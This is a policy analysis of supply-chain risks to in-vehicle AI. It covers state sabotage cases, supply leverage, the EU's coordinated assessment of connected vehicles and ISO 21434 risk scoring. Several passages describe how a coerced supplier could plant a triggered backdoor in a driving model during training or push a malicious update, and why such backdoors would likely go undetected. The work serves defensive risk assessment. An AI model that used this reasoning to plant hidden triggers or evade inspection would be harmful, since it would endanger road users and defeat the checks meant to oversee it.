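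Israel's attack through Hezbollah's pagers and walkie-talkies is the only case here in which a state certainly sabotaged a product through its supply chain in order to kill. It disproves the claim that no government would do this. It also shows that a buyer's inspection may miss the sabotage. Hezbollah had every reason to be suspicious, but Reuters reported that it passed the pagers through airport security scanners and found nothing. The walkie-talkies had been in use for much longer, and according to The Washington Post, Israel used them only to listen in for nine years while keeping the option of detonating them. Hidden access to cars could likewise be used first for intelligence and later as a weapon.

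The comparison has serious limits:

- Israel did not coerce a manufacturer. The pagers carried the brand of the Taiwanese company Gold Apollo, and former Israeli agents told the American broadcaster CBS that it had not known about the operation. Israel used companies that it had set up or controlled, so it did not have to rely on the silence of unwilling managers.
- The alteration was physical. It did not have to survive retraining, updates or a carmaker's integration work, as a backdoor in a driving model would.
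- The operation had a single customer, and that customer bought in secret because it was a target. A carmaker orders openly from firms it can visit, and its vehicles need type approval.
- Israel was already in armed conflict with Hezbollah. A government that sabotaged cars in a country with which it was at peace would be starting a conflict, and it would damage the exports of its own industry.

The pager case is therefore strong evidence of what a state may be willing to do to an enemy, but only weak evidence about whether a state could make an established carmaker do the same.

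### Nexperia and the rare earths

Governments use supply leverage much more openly. Two disputes in 2025 stopped car production within weeks.

Nexperia is a chipmaker based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. It makes simple parts such as diodes and transistors, of which a car needs hundreds. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law to gain the power to block company decisions, because it feared that the chief executive was moving production and knowledge out of Europe. A court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive a week later. On 4 October China's commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting finished chips. About 70% of Nexperia's European-made chips went to China for packaging, so the ban cut off most of the supply.

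Honda stopped its car plant in Celaya, Mexico, at the end of October and reduced production in the United States and Canada. It expected the chip shortage to reduce its operating profit by about 150 billion yen. After Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October, China exempted chips for civilian use from the ban. On 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order, an important concession to China. But Wingtech did not regain control of the company. The court did not reinstate the chief executive, and in February 2026 it ordered an investigation into the company's management.

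The rare-earth controls affected more firms. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced new tariffs, China began to require export licences for seven rare-earth elements and for magnets containing them. Electric motors and many small parts, such as those in power steering, need these magnets. China's magnet exports in May were about 74% lower than a year earlier. Ford closed its Explorer plant in Chicago for a week, Suzuki interrupted production of the Swift in Japan, and the European suppliers' association reported in early June that several production lines had stopped. By then, China had approved only about a quarter of the European suppliers' licence applications.

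The two governments then bargained. China sped up its licensing in the summer, and the United States lifted restrictions on exports of chip-design software. In October China announced much wider controls. After Trump and Xi met, it suspended those controls for a year, but the April licensing requirement remained in force. The United States lowered some tariffs and suspended, also for a year, a rule extending its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted firms. These agreements also covered soybeans, port fees and fentanyl, so it is hard to say exactly what China gained by restricting magnet exports.

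Dependence of this kind can be partly measured. In *Structural Consequences of Policy-Based Interventions on the Global Supply Chain Network*, Karbevska, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a network of 18,833 companies in the electric-vehicle supply chain, mainly from data collected in 2023, and simulated a search for additional suppliers outside China. Companies in Europe could not find one for 14 products, and companies in North America could not find one for 13. The affected European companies were mostly German. When the simulation required European companies to buy only from within Europe, the number of products with no alternative supplier rose to 552.

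The figure of fourteen may understate the risk, because the simulation accounts for whether another supplier of the same kind of product exists, but not for how soon a carmaker could switch to it. Honda's plant stopped even though other companies make diodes and transistors. A carmaker has to test and approve a replacement before installing it, and supply leverage lasts until that is done. Karbevska and colleagues also filled gaps in their data by using language models to extract product names from company websites, so the exact counts are less reliable than the difference between them.

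### Could supply leverage buy a change to software?

In both disputes, the known concessions concerned trade rules, licences and control over a company. Nobody has reported that China asked a foreign carmaker to alter its software in return for chips or magnets. This could be because such a demand would be secret, so whether it would work is still worth considering.

A government that withholds parts would find it harder to make a company secretly change a driving model than to get a tariff lowered, because it could not announce the demand publicly or easily check compliance. The company would be outside the government's jurisdiction and could report the demand to its own authorities, causing serious diplomatic damage to the government that made it. Engineers in Stuttgart or Detroit who complied would risk prison at home, and a magnet shortage would not excuse them. The government could not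 easily check that the company had planted a working backdoor unless it received the model and the trigger. It would also have to keep up the threat, because the company could remove the backdoor as soon as it found another supplier.

Pressure on a whole industry is especially unsuitable for sabotage because it attracts attention from ministers and journalists, which a saboteur wants to avoid. It also pushes buyers to find other sources, so a government has less leverage each time it applies such pressure.

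Smaller demands are more realistic. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that China's commerce ministry was asking rare-earth licence applicants for sensitive information, including production details and customer lists. A company that needs magnets within days may hand over more than it would like. It might treat a request for technical documents about a driving computer as routine paperwork, although those documents could help the state's specialists search for weaknesses. There is no evidence that the ministry has asked for driving models or source code.

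A government could also use supply leverage to protect access it already has. It might withhold parts until another country dropped a planned ban on a driving-software supplier. This would be an ordinary trade demand, easy to state and verify, and meeting it would leave in place a supplier that the government could later coerce at home. The Nexperia case is fairly close to this, because the dispute was about who controls a supplier. The Dutch government gave up its special powers, at least temporarily, once car production was at risk.

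Supply leverage alone is thus a poor tool for changing software in secret. A state with jurisdiction over a supplier does not need it, because it can order the change directly. Any other state would be asking a foreign company to commit a serious crime. The more likely danger is that governments under economic pressure will keep risky suppliers in their markets.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who acted, and was a state behind it? | What changed | How it came to light | Closeness to coerced change of in-vehicle AI |
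|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm machines, 2022 | Manufacturer, by the EU's account; no known state order | Existing remote lock used | The thieves could not start the machines | Medium for remote commands, low for AI |
| Newag trains, reported 2023 | Disputed; Newag denies any locks; no state role alleged | Locks tied to place, date and time standing still | Repeated failures, then analysis of the code | Medium: hidden function in a vehicle, but no coercion and no learned model |
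| Deye inverters, 2024 | Manufacturer's software; commercial dispute | Devices stopped in certain countries | Messages on the displays | Medium: control of exported products by location |
| Undocumented radios, reported 2025 | Unknown | Possible extra connection | Anonymous accounts of equipment inspections | Uncertain, as nobody has published the evidence |
| Pagers, 2024 | Israel | Explosives hidden in the product | The attack itself | High for a state's willingness, low for method and coercion |
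| Nexperia, 2025 | Chinese government, after Dutch intervention | Finished chips withheld | Public export ban | High for supply leverage, low for altered behaviour |
| Rare earths, 2025 | Chinese government | Magnets and materials delayed or withheld | Public licensing rules | High for supply leverage, low for altered behaviour |

No case involves a manufacturer being coerced into secretly changing its product. When a manufacturer's software interfered with its customers' machines, the known or alleged motives were commercial or protective. When a state certainly acted, it used its own front companies or openly withheld goods.

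### Why successful operations would be missing

The table contains only cases that came to light, most of them because the effect was too obvious to miss. A covert alteration that has not yet been triggered has no such effect. If it later caused a single crash, investigators might well attribute it to an ordinary error by the driving software.

A clean record is good evidence that products have not been altered only if outsiders are good at finding alterations. Suppose states have secretly altered $k$ products, and each alteration independently has a probability $d$ of becoming public. The chance that none becomes public is $(1-d)^k$. For illustration, if $k$ is 10, this chance is about 60% when $d$ is 5% and about 0.1% when $d$ is 50%. For driving models, $d$ is probably small, because the best-known vehicle tests did not look for hidden behaviour at all.

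At least one past operation stayed secret for decades. From 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer of cipher machines, and sold rigged machines to governments around the world. Journalists had raised suspicions by the 1990s, but the full story came out only in February 2020, when The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF published it, drawing on internal intelligence histories. A list of sabotaged products compiled in 1985 would have missed this case, one of the most successful. In one respect, Crypto AG is closer to the threat to vehicles than the pagers are, because a real manufacturer with ordinary customers sold the altered product for years and most of its employees did not know.

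A hidden function can also stay secret after it is found. Dragon Sector published its findings on the Polish trains in December 2023. Gizmodo's *Polish Train-Bricking Scandal Reportedly Kept Under Wraps by Government Officials* cites a report by the Polish news site Onet that the group had informed officials a year earlier and the matter had reached the prime minister. A carmaker that found a backdoor in a supplier's AI model might have even stronger reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting its share price, avoiding a recall or complying with a request from an intelligence service that wanted to watch the attacker.

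The lack of known cases is not evidence that hidden operations exist, and some attacks would be harder to hide than others. If a state had stopped thousands of cars at once, the owners would have noticed, whatever the manufacturer said. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that no state has yet used in-vehicle software for an attack on that scale. It is much weaker evidence that cars contain no backdoors waiting to be activated.

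## What the EU's panel of experts concluded

There is no recorded case of a state altering in-vehicle AI, so the EU asked experts to judge how likely it is. The result is the EU coordinated assessment of connected and automated vehicles, dated 30 January 2026. The Commission released it two weeks later, alongside the supply chain toolbox and a similar assessment of detection equipment for borders and customs. All three documents are available from the European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026).

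### Who assessed the risk, and how

The legal basis is Article 22 of the NIS2 Directive, the EU's cybersecurity law for critical sectors. It allows the NIS Cooperation Group, working with the Commission and ENISA, to assess the security of supply chains for particular digital products, systems and services. The Commission chooses which ones, after consulting the group and ENISA.

Article 22 covers technical risks and, where relevant, non-technical risk factors, which are features of a supplier's legal, political or ownership situation rather than flaws in its product. This allowed the experts to consider pressure from a foreign government. Weber and Pericàs Riera pointed out that the EU's General Safety Regulation, which sets safety and cybersecurity requirements for vehicles, does not take a manufacturer's country of origin into account. But Article 22 provides only for an assessment, and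 the resulting document does not bind governments or carmakers.

The NIS Cooperation Group says it worked in three phases. Member states first asked national experts from various sectors to identify the most relevant risks. The same experts then categorised each risk by impact and likelihood, and gave their reasons. Finally, the group's delegates discussed the results in a workshop and long follow-up talks, and drew up the conclusions and recommendations. The delegates represent national governments, the Commission and ENISA, so the conclusions are official positions as well as expert opinion.

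The experts identified 107 risks. Fourteen received the highest score given, "critical" impact with "medium" likelihood, and the experts rated no risk both critical and highly likely. The group regards this score as the point at which EU countries may have to act together and can no longer dismiss a risk as too unlikely. It does not rank the 14 against each other. Most involve outside attackers, who might, for example, make a car's battery overheat or plant a backdoor in an open-source library that many vehicle operating systems use.

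### The scenarios of state influence

The descriptions of three of the 14 top risks mention a hostile third country. The malicious update scenario (RS_82 in the group's numbering) mentions only "an attacker", but the group says it greatly amplifies the supplier scenarios.

| Scenario | What happens | Are existing rules enough, in the group's view? |
|---|---|---|
| RS_17 | A hostile third country pressures a vehicle manufacturer in its jurisdiction to put hidden, malicious hardware, software, updates or settings into its products, in order to physically manipulate the fleet | No |
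| RS_20 | A hostile third country puts the same pressure, for the same purpose, on a Tier 1 supplier, such as a maker of control units or sensors or a cloud provider | No |
| RS_51 | A hostile third country changes driver assistance or automated driving during training, so that it behaves unexpectedly in specific situations abroad. It might dangerously misread the road, or serve as a weapon at a chosen moment or after a command | Not if a state can coerce the supplier |
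| RS_82 | An attacker manipulates an over-the-air update to deliver malicious software, a malicious patch or malicious settings | Yes against outsiders, if manufacturers apply the rules properly; no against a manufacturer's own malicious update |

RS_17 and RS_20 explicitly describe coercion, but RS_51 does not specify how the state gets into the training process. The state could pressure the company that trains the model or hack the company's servers. The group links RS_51 to coercion in its chapter on high-risk suppliers, but the sentence making the link is missing some words, so it is hard to tell how close the group thinks the connection is.

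Updates increase the risk in the supplier scenarios because a coerced company can wait until after type approval to act, and because a malicious update looks like an ordinary one at first. The company also bypasses many of the controls that type approval requires, because it uses its own access to the vehicle.

None of the top scenarios concerns a Tier 2 or Tier 3 supplier. This fits the experiments with driving models, in which a firm that supplies only data or a small part faces more obstacles than one that controls the complete software. However, the group says its concerns extend to components that an attacker could use to carry out the same scenarios.

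The experts listed 18 scenarios involving high-risk suppliers, 16 of which did not receive the top score. Several of these 16 concern data that suppliers collect in Europe and might hand to a foreign government. The experts gave them a lower impact score because such collection is already happening. This reasoning is strange, since ongoing collection should raise the likelihood score and has little bearing on the harm. The group adds that the lower score does not make the risk to EU security any less real.

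### What the experts had to go on

The experts considered attacks on onboard AI plausible, although they knew of none and expected any attack to be hard to prove or attribute. They also said that the risk of a hostile state changing in-vehicle AI would be "highly complex to assess". These caveats apply most strongly to RS_51, which received the same score as attacks that researchers have carried out on real cars.

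The published evidence that the group cites on driving AI does not really fit RS_51 either. It includes stickers that made a model misread road signs in 2018, and fake road signs on a digital billboard that made a car stop in 2020. The most recent example is a 2025 experiment in which researchers 110 metres away sent false signals to the lidar of a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h. All of these attacks mislead a model that nobody has altered, which is a separate scenario (RS_50). The group cites no experiment in which someone planted a backdoor in a driving model during training, although researchers had been publishing such experiments since 2017. The case for RS_51 is therefore stronger than the group presents, at least on whether the attack is technically possible.

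For the manufacturer and Tier 1 scenarios, the group relies on existing remote functions, such as anti-theft locks, and on the Norwegian bus test. It writes that researchers "found an undisclosed functionality" that lets the manufacturer stop the bus. Ruter had reported only an access path that Yutong could "in theory" use to stop the bus. The group's general point does not depend on this example, because many carmakers openly advertise remote immobilisation, but an official assessment should have kept Ruter's qualification.

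### What "medium" likelihood means

The group followed a method it had developed from earlier assessments of telecommunications, electricity and 5G networks. The document describing this method is internal. The published assessment does not define "medium" or give the number of experts or the spread of their scores.

The spread of ratings matters because a middling score can result from complete disagreement. Suppose ten experts rate a risk from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). The average is 3 if all ten choose 3, but also if five choose 1 and five choose 5. A reader of the EU assessment cannot tell which case is closer to what happened with RS_51, or whether the group used averages at all.

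The likelihood categories also don't specify a time period. An event with a 5% chance of happening in any one year has about a 40% chance of happening within ten years, if the years are independent. Two experts could therefore agree on the facts but choose different categories because one was thinking about next year and the other about the lifetime of a car.

The group's wording adds to the uncertainty. It describes the forced misuse of a supplier's access as "not highly likely", which is compatible with a medium score. But it also calls this a "black swan" event, which suggests a lower score, since the term usually means a rare and extreme event that past experience gives no reason to expect. Perhaps the group used the term loosely to stress the size of the damage.

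Some of this material may need to stay secret, because experts may have drawn on classified information and detailed scores could show an attacker where defences are weakest. But neither reason applies to the definition of "medium" or to the number of people who took part. IANS's *Chinese‑made devices pose growing security risks to Western infrastructure* reports on a study in which the Center for European Policy Analysis, a think tank, calls for a common method of assessing such risks. The think tank argues that this would let governments compare their reasoning without sharing confidential evidence.

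The document is advisory, but the experts' scoring method could soon matter more. Mondaq's *From Cybersecurity To Supply Chain Sovereignty In CSA2* explains that, under a proposed revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act, a coordinated assessment could lead the Commission to examine a particular country and then list high-risk suppliers from it. A company facing restrictions as a result would have good reason to ask how the experts arrived at their scores.

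### Mistakes in the published text

The assessment contains several mistakes, one of which affects the scenario about training. The group's conclusions describe state pressure to change the functioning of in-vehicle AI but cite RS_50, the scenario in which an attacker misleads the AI with adversarial techniques. The number should almost certainly be RS_51, which does not appear in the conclusions. Because the group also lists RS_50 among the risks that type approval already addresses, someone who read only the conclusions could think that existing rules deal with a state's interference in training.

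The conclusions also list the malicious update (RS_82) among the risks that type approval addresses, but the chapter on suppliers' risks builds on an earlier finding that existing measures do not adequately capture intentional malicious updates. Both statements can be true if the conclusions refer to an outsider tampering with an update and the earlier finding refers to a manufacturer writing a malicious one. The conclusions do not explain this distinction, which is essential for judging coercion.

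There are also less important errors. The number ranges for the risk groups add up to 105, with RS_01 and RS_02 missing. The introduction gives EU imports from China in 2024 as €781 billion for cars and €784 billion for parts, each more than the EU's total imports from China that year. Somebody probably copied the product codes instead of the values, since 781 and 784 are the codes for cars and car parts in the international classification of traded goods. These errors don't change the experts' scores, but they suggest that nobody checked the final text very carefully.

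### What the group recommended

The group made 16 recommendations, half of them to the Commission. The most important is that the Commission and the member states find proportionate ways to reduce dependence on high-risk suppliers, prioritising the systems that process sensor data and make driving decisions, connectivity, and vehicle controls that can receive remote updates. The group also recommended that the Commission develop guidelines on where companies may store sensitive non-personal data, and use the scenarios in cybersecurity exercises.

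The group recommends that member states apply the supply chain toolbox to vehicles. This includes adopting national rules that let them restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers from critical supply chains, buying from several suppliers and sharing information about incidents. The group asks carmakers to include the identified risks in their risk management, secure their cloud systems better and tell customers more about the data their cars produce.

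To address RS_51, the group recommends choosing suppliers more carefully. None of its recommendations involves scanning driving models for hidden behaviour or checking their training data. This is defensible, since the available scanning methods need access that buyers often lack and cannot find every backdoor. But inspection could still catch a careless attacker, and the group could have recommended it as an additional measure.

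Buying from several suppliers also protects less against sabotage than against withheld parts. A carmaker with a second source of perception software can switch to it if the first stops delivering. But if the first supplier has planted a backdoor, every car running its software remains affected until the carmaker replaces that software.

The group names no hostile country. NÚKIB, the Czech cybersecurity agency that helped lead the work on the toolbox, calls it "strictly actor and technology-agnostic" in *The EU has introduced a new tool*. Naming no country makes it easier for 27 governments to agree, but it leaves each of them to decide which suppliers the recommendations concern. Mondaq notes that, by most accounts, fewer than half of EU countries acted on the similar voluntary recommendations for 5G networks in 2020. The group will review progress with the toolbox after a year, according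 to the European Commission's *EU launches new toolbox to strengthen ICT supply chain security* (2026).

### How industry, China and analysts responded

Most published reactions concern the proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act, which the Commission presented on 20 January 2026, and touch on the assessment only indirectly. In the most detailed response from a carmaker, the BMW Group (2026) argues that UN Regulation 155 already requires manufacturers to consider compromised suppliers, manipulated components and malicious updates, and that the real problem is weak enforcement. It says that authorities mostly review manufacturers' procedures and that their vehicle tests are often too vague. BMW wants concrete test cases for the whole EU and notes that China already uses them.

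BMW and the NIS Cooperation Group agree that the bodies responsible for type approval lack the resources to deal with complex cybersecurity risks. Better tests would probably help against outside attackers but would do little about RS_17, in which the manufacturer acts for the attacker. Regulation 155 relies on the manufacturer to analyse threats and put protections in place. BMW treats possible government influence over suppliers as a policy question separate from cybersecurity. The cause is political, but the result would be malicious software in a vehicle, which cybersecurity rules are supposed to prevent.

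BMW has a stronger argument about imports. It reads the proposed supply chain rules as covering companies' activities inside the EU, but not cars that foreign companies build elsewhere and sell in Europe. If this is correct, the rules would burden European factories and miss the most direct version of RS_17. BMW has an interest in the outcome, since it wants the new rules to exclude vehicle manufacturing. ZVEI, the German electrical and digital industry association, also wants to limit the rules to sectors of high criticality, which would leave out carmakers. In *Cybersecurity Act II* (2026), BusinessEurope prefers one EU approach to 27 national ones but asks for stronger legal safeguards around the Commission's power to designate and restrict suppliers.

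The Chinese government objected before the assessment was public. A foreign ministry spokesman said that Chinese companies had never endangered Europe's national security and warned the EU against protectionism (Free Malaysia Today, *EU’s plan to phase out high-risk tech draws fire from China’s Huawei*, 2026). A day later, the commerce ministry accused the EU of discrimination and "excessive securitization" (Wang, *China voices opposition to EU's 'discriminatory' plans for tech firms*, 2026). China has since raised the EU's proposal at the World Trade Organization and argued that the EU has not sufficiently justified its appeal to national security (Yicai Global, *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*).

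Huawei objected to excluding suppliers "based on country of origin, rather than factual evidence and technical standards". This objection is fair where evidence can exist before an attack. With RS_17 and RS_51, however, there may be nothing to find until the attack happens, so a government that waited for proof would act too late to prevent the harm. The objection is stronger against the experts' unpublished method, because a supplier cannot challenge a judgement without knowing how the experts reached it.

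Independent analysts have mostly accepted the group's view that existing rules leave a gap. *Cybersecurity in the connected and autonomous vehicle supply chain* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, describes suppliers under pressure from foreign governments as the clearest example of what type approval cannot cover. It advises companies to map their suppliers, consider which countries' laws apply to those suppliers, and write audit and testing rights into contracts. A contract may be little help against a supplier under secret orders, but a refusal to allow an agreed audit would at least be a warning. MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, says the EU has made good progress on vehicle cybersecurity but also needs rules for verifying whether suppliers are trustworthy.

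Politicians have focused more on data than the experts did. On 4 November 2026, fourteen members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to have ENISA assess BYD and to consider designating it a high-risk supplier. Motor1's *Europe Wants BYD Investigated Over Spying Fears. Company Responds* reports that they are worried about cameras, microphones and location data. BYD replied that its European business does not make such data available to anyone in China. Even if true, this does not address RS_17, because a manufacturer can send a malicious update to cars in Europe without taking any data out.

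### How the US Commerce Department reasoned

The US Commerce Department raised a similar concern but did not score a list of risks. In 2024 it asked for comments on six vehicle systems, including driver assistance and battery management. It then focused on two, connectivity and automated driving, because it believed malicious access to them could let an adversary collect sensitive data and manipulate cars on American roads. Its legal test was whether transactions with certain foreign suppliers posed an "undue or unacceptable" risk. The prohibitions that followed in January 2025 apply whether or not anyone has found a flaw in a product.

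The department argues that China and Russia can compel companies under their jurisdiction, that those companies have access to vehicles through their products, and that misuse of that access could do serious harm. The NIS Cooperation Group reasons in much the same way about high-risk suppliers, but the department names the countries. The department also published its proposal and its reasons, and responded to comments before issuing the final rule, so outsiders can see which steps they disagree with. This is difficult with the EU's scores. Neither document gives a probability that a state would order an attack.

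The US connected vehicle rule covers automated driving software from Level 3 upwards, while RS_51 also includes driver assistance. The EU's scope better matches the cars now on the road, because Level 2 systems, which control both steering and speed, are far more common than higher-level ones. An attentive driver may be able to correct a sudden error if there is enough time.

American officials and experts do not always explain their conclusions in such detail. In *Taking a Bigger Byte*, testimony to a US congressional commission, Miller (2026) described modern cars as a significant cybersecurity risk, partly because the software that controls them is complex and opaque. The news aggregator Head Topics reported in *EU Lawmakers Demand Security Review of BYD Vehicles Amid Spy Concerns* that the US military barred Chinese-made vehicles from Kadena Air Base in Japan in October 2026. The military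 reportedly called the risk "unmitigable" without giving technical details, so the ban shows how seriously it takes the risk but adds no evidence about what the vehicles can do.

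## Methods for rating suppliers and estimating likelihood

The EU's experts sorted their scenarios into likelihood categories but did not publish their method. Carmakers have to make a similar judgement about every car model they want to sell, because UN Regulation 155 requires a risk assessment of the vehicle for type approval. The usual procedure for this assessment is public. Governments rate suppliers by separate criteria. Neither the carmakers' procedure nor the governments' criteria produce a probability that a state will order a supplier to alter a driving model, and direct calculations of that probability can easily differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

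### The carmaker's threat analysis

ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cybersecurity, defines a procedure called threat analysis and risk assessment. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) describes the steps. Engineers first list the assets that need protection, such as the correct working of a perception model. They then describe damage scenarios, such as a car hitting a pedestrian because it did not brake, and rate the harm to road users from negligible to severe for safety, financial loss, vehicle operation and privacy.

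A threat scenario describes what would have to happen to the asset, such as someone altering the model so that it overlooks pedestrians. An attack path lists the steps an attacker would take to do this, such as entering the training servers, changing the data and waiting for the carmaker to install the new model. The engineers rate the feasibility of each path from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same threat, they can give the threat the rating of the most feasible path.

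Impact and feasibility together give a risk value from 1 to 5. The standard's example matrix looks like this:

| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a worked example, *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) assigns a risk value of 4 to a threat with major safety impact and high feasibility, and 2 to one with moderate impact and medium feasibility. The carmaker then decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept each risk.

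Carmakers can choose how to rate the feasibility of an attack. The most detailed of the standard's three example methods gives more points the longer an attack takes, the more expertise and equipment it needs, the more closely guarded the necessary knowledge is, and the harder it is to get access (the "window of opportunity"). *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) reproduces example values in which a total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) describes software that scores attack methods on these five factors and adds up the points along the most feasible path.

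### The same attack by an outsider and by the supplier

Suppose the attack is to plant a backdoor in a perception model during training. An outsider would first have to break into the supplier's systems, but the supplier already has access because it trains the model. The points in this table are the standard's example values, but the level chosen for each factor is only illustrative.

| Factor | Outsider | Supplier that trains the model |
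|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months (17) | Up to one month (4) |
| Expertise | Several experts (8) | One expert (6) |
| Knowledge | Confidential (7) | Already has it (0) |
| Window of opportunity | Difficult (10) | Unlimited (0) |
| Equipment | Specialised (4) | Standard (0) |
| Total | 46: very low feasibility | 10: high feasibility |
| Risk value if the impact is severe | 2 | 5 |

The outsider's rating would stay very low even if the attack took only a month, since the total would still be 33. The supplier's rating changes more easily. If its engineers needed up to six months to develop and test the backdoor, the total would be 23 and the feasibility low. This lower rating makes little sense, because six months is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed, but a supplier's engineers can work on the model for years without raising suspicion. An analyst might also give the supplier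 7 points for confidential knowledge because the public does not have it, which would raise the original total to 17 and lower the feasibility to medium. The supplier's feasibility stays high in both cases only if the analyst scores each factor by what the supplier still lacks.

Analysts disagree about such choices. Breier and Hou cite work by Greiner and colleagues, who found that the points method gives inconsistent results and that analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently. Breier and Hou rated an attack that uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a chip while it checks its software. It received each of the four possible ratings, depending on who carried it out and whether someone had already worked out the method. If its impact were major, the risk value would range from 1 to 4. Published research on backdoors probably affects ratings in a similar way, since later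 attackers need less time and expertise even if nothing in the car has changed.

The standard's two simpler methods suit suppliers even less. One looks only at the type of access, so that an attack over a network is always highly feasible and an attack that requires physical contact always has very low feasibility. An analyst who classed tampering at a sensor factory as physical would have to give it the lowest rating, although the factory's staff handle every unit. The other method borrows a formula from a scoring system for software flaws:

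$$E = 8.22 \cdot V \cdot C \cdot P \cdot U$$

Here $V$ stands for the type of access, $C$ for the attack's complexity, $P$ for the privileges it requires and $U$ for whether a user must act. The score for a network attack can reach 3.89 if the attacker needs no privileges. If the attacker needs high privileges, such as control of an update server, $P$ normally falls from 0.85 to 0.27 and the highest possible score falls to 1.23, not far above the upper limit of 1.05 for very low feasibility. The formula treats the need for high privileges as an obstacle, even though a supplier that distributes updates already has them.

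If an analyst scores suppliers realistically, every firm that trains a safety-critical model gets a 5, whether it works in Munich or Shanghai. These firms may differ greatly in how likely they are to carry out the attack, but the five factors do not include intent or exposure to coercion. A carmaker cannot treat all its suppliers as attackers, so it will probably assume that they are honest. If it accepts a risk on that assumption, the standard requires it to record its reasons as a "cybersecurity claim", which an authority could at least question.

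Breier and Hou propose a better way to rate attacks on hardware, but they exclude tampering in the supply chain because the attacker's opportunities and the available evidence are different. One of their ideas is still useful for suppliers. They say that path $P'$ dominates path $P$ if $P'$ can cause at least the same damage and is no harder on any of the five factors:

$$C(P') \supseteq C(P) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbf{v}(P') \le \mathbf{v}(P)$$

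$C$ is the set of damage scenarios a path can cause, and $\mathbf{v}$ is the list of the path's five factor levels. For a state that only wants to stop a fleet and can give orders to the operator of a remote stop command, the command dominates a backdoor in the driving model, so removing the command would be more urgent than scanning the model. But the command does not dominate a backdoor that makes cars overlook pedestrians.

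Another of their rules is harder to apply to suppliers. They give hardware no credit for resisting an attack until there is evidence that it does, and a description of its protective measures does not count. By the same rule, a supplier's promise to refuse illegal orders would earn no credit. But unlike a chip's resistance to attack, a company's reaction to a secret order cannot be tested in advance.

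Few researchers have applied the standard's full procedure to driving AI. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) mentions one study that did so for perception, with adversarial attacks on traffic signs as one of its scenarios, and another by Grosse and colleagues that rated the exposure and severity of attacks but did not complete the procedure. Breier and Hou also report Schröder and Breier's finding that an attacker's effort against a driving model cannot be expressed as a single value, although the points method expresses it as one.

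### What a risk matrix hides

Even with perfect ratings, the matrix can rank risks in the wrong order. Suppose one attack has a 10% chance of happening in a year and would cost €10 million, and another has a 0.1% chance and would cost €5 billion. The expected annual losses are €1 million and €5 million. Under the carmaker's categories, the first attack might have major impact and high feasibility, and the second severe impact and low feasibility. The matrix would then give the first a 4 and the second a 3, so the smaller risk would get attention first.

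In his 2008 article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox described this kind of reversal and found that a typical matrix can reliably compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks. Its rankings can be worse than random when the most harmful events are also the rarest, and most people would describe sabotage by a state as both rare and very harmful.

The top category also has no upper limit, so a crash that kills one pedestrian and an attack that makes thousands of cars crash on the same day are both rated severe. This matters especially for driving models because a supplier normally delivers the same model to a whole fleet. Breier and Hou address this by asking separately whether an attack affects more than one vehicle.

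In *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components*, Camacho, Couce-Vieira and colleagues (2024) complain that most approaches to AI risk go no further than risk matrices, despite their well-known shortcomings. Matrices remain in use because they are quick and need little data. A carmaker with hundreds of threat scenarios may reasonably use one to decide which to examine first, as long as it does not treat a low score as proof that a risk is small.

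### The EU's criteria for suppliers

Governments have tried to assess what the carmaker's analysis leaves out. The EU's supply chain toolbox takes its criteria from an earlier toolbox for 5G networks, where governments faced a similar question about Huawei. Before the supply chain toolbox was published, Weber and Pericàs Riera urged the EU to extend the 5G approach to connected vehicles.

The NIS Cooperation Group recommends two separate judgements. A supplier is critical if a disruption, compromise or modification of its products could seriously affect public safety or the EU's internal market. Size is not decisive, since a small cloud provider can be critical if an emergency service depends on it. National authorities should then check which critical suppliers are also high-risk. The original 5G criteria are:

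- how likely a third country is to interfere with the supplier, judged by its links to that country's government, the country's laws and democratic checks, the supplier's ownership, and any other means of pressure, including where it manufactures
- whether the supplier can assure supply
- the quality of its products and cybersecurity, including its control over its own suppliers

The toolbox expands the second criterion to cover a supplier's ability to "deliver something unauthorized", which describes a malicious update well. It also adds two criteria about the supplier's home country: whether the EU or its member states have publicly said that attackers operate from there, and whether the country collects software vulnerabilities for use in attacks. China requires manufacturers to report newly found flaws to the state, which is relevant to the latter, but this rule alone does not prove that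 the state uses the flaws in attacks.

These criteria are suggestions, and the toolbox gives no weights or pass mark, so two countries could apply them correctly to the same supplier and reach opposite conclusions.

The toolbox also contains eleven risk scenarios, which authorities can adapt to their own sectors. The group sorted them by cause and by whether something failed to arrive or something harmful did:

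| Cause | Something needed does not arrive | Something harmful arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious action | Ransomware at an IT service provider; political tension affecting a foreign supplier | Attack on a cloud provider through a software update; counterfeit parts |
| System failure | Outdated network equipment fails at a government agency | Faulty hard drives fail in several hospitals |
| Human error | Data centre overheats | Faulty software update |
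| External event | Dependence on one supplier; natural disaster or pandemic; rising costs and trade disruption | None |

In the counterfeit parts scenario, attackers break into a small supplier's systems and place manipulated parts in its stock. The carmaker installs them without its usual checks because it trusts the firm that shipped them, and the attackers can then track vehicles or cause failures that endanger particular people. The supplier here is a victim, whereas the scenario about political tension involves a high-risk supplier under a foreign government's influence. That supplier withholds updates and audit reports, moves data abroad and finally stops deliveries.

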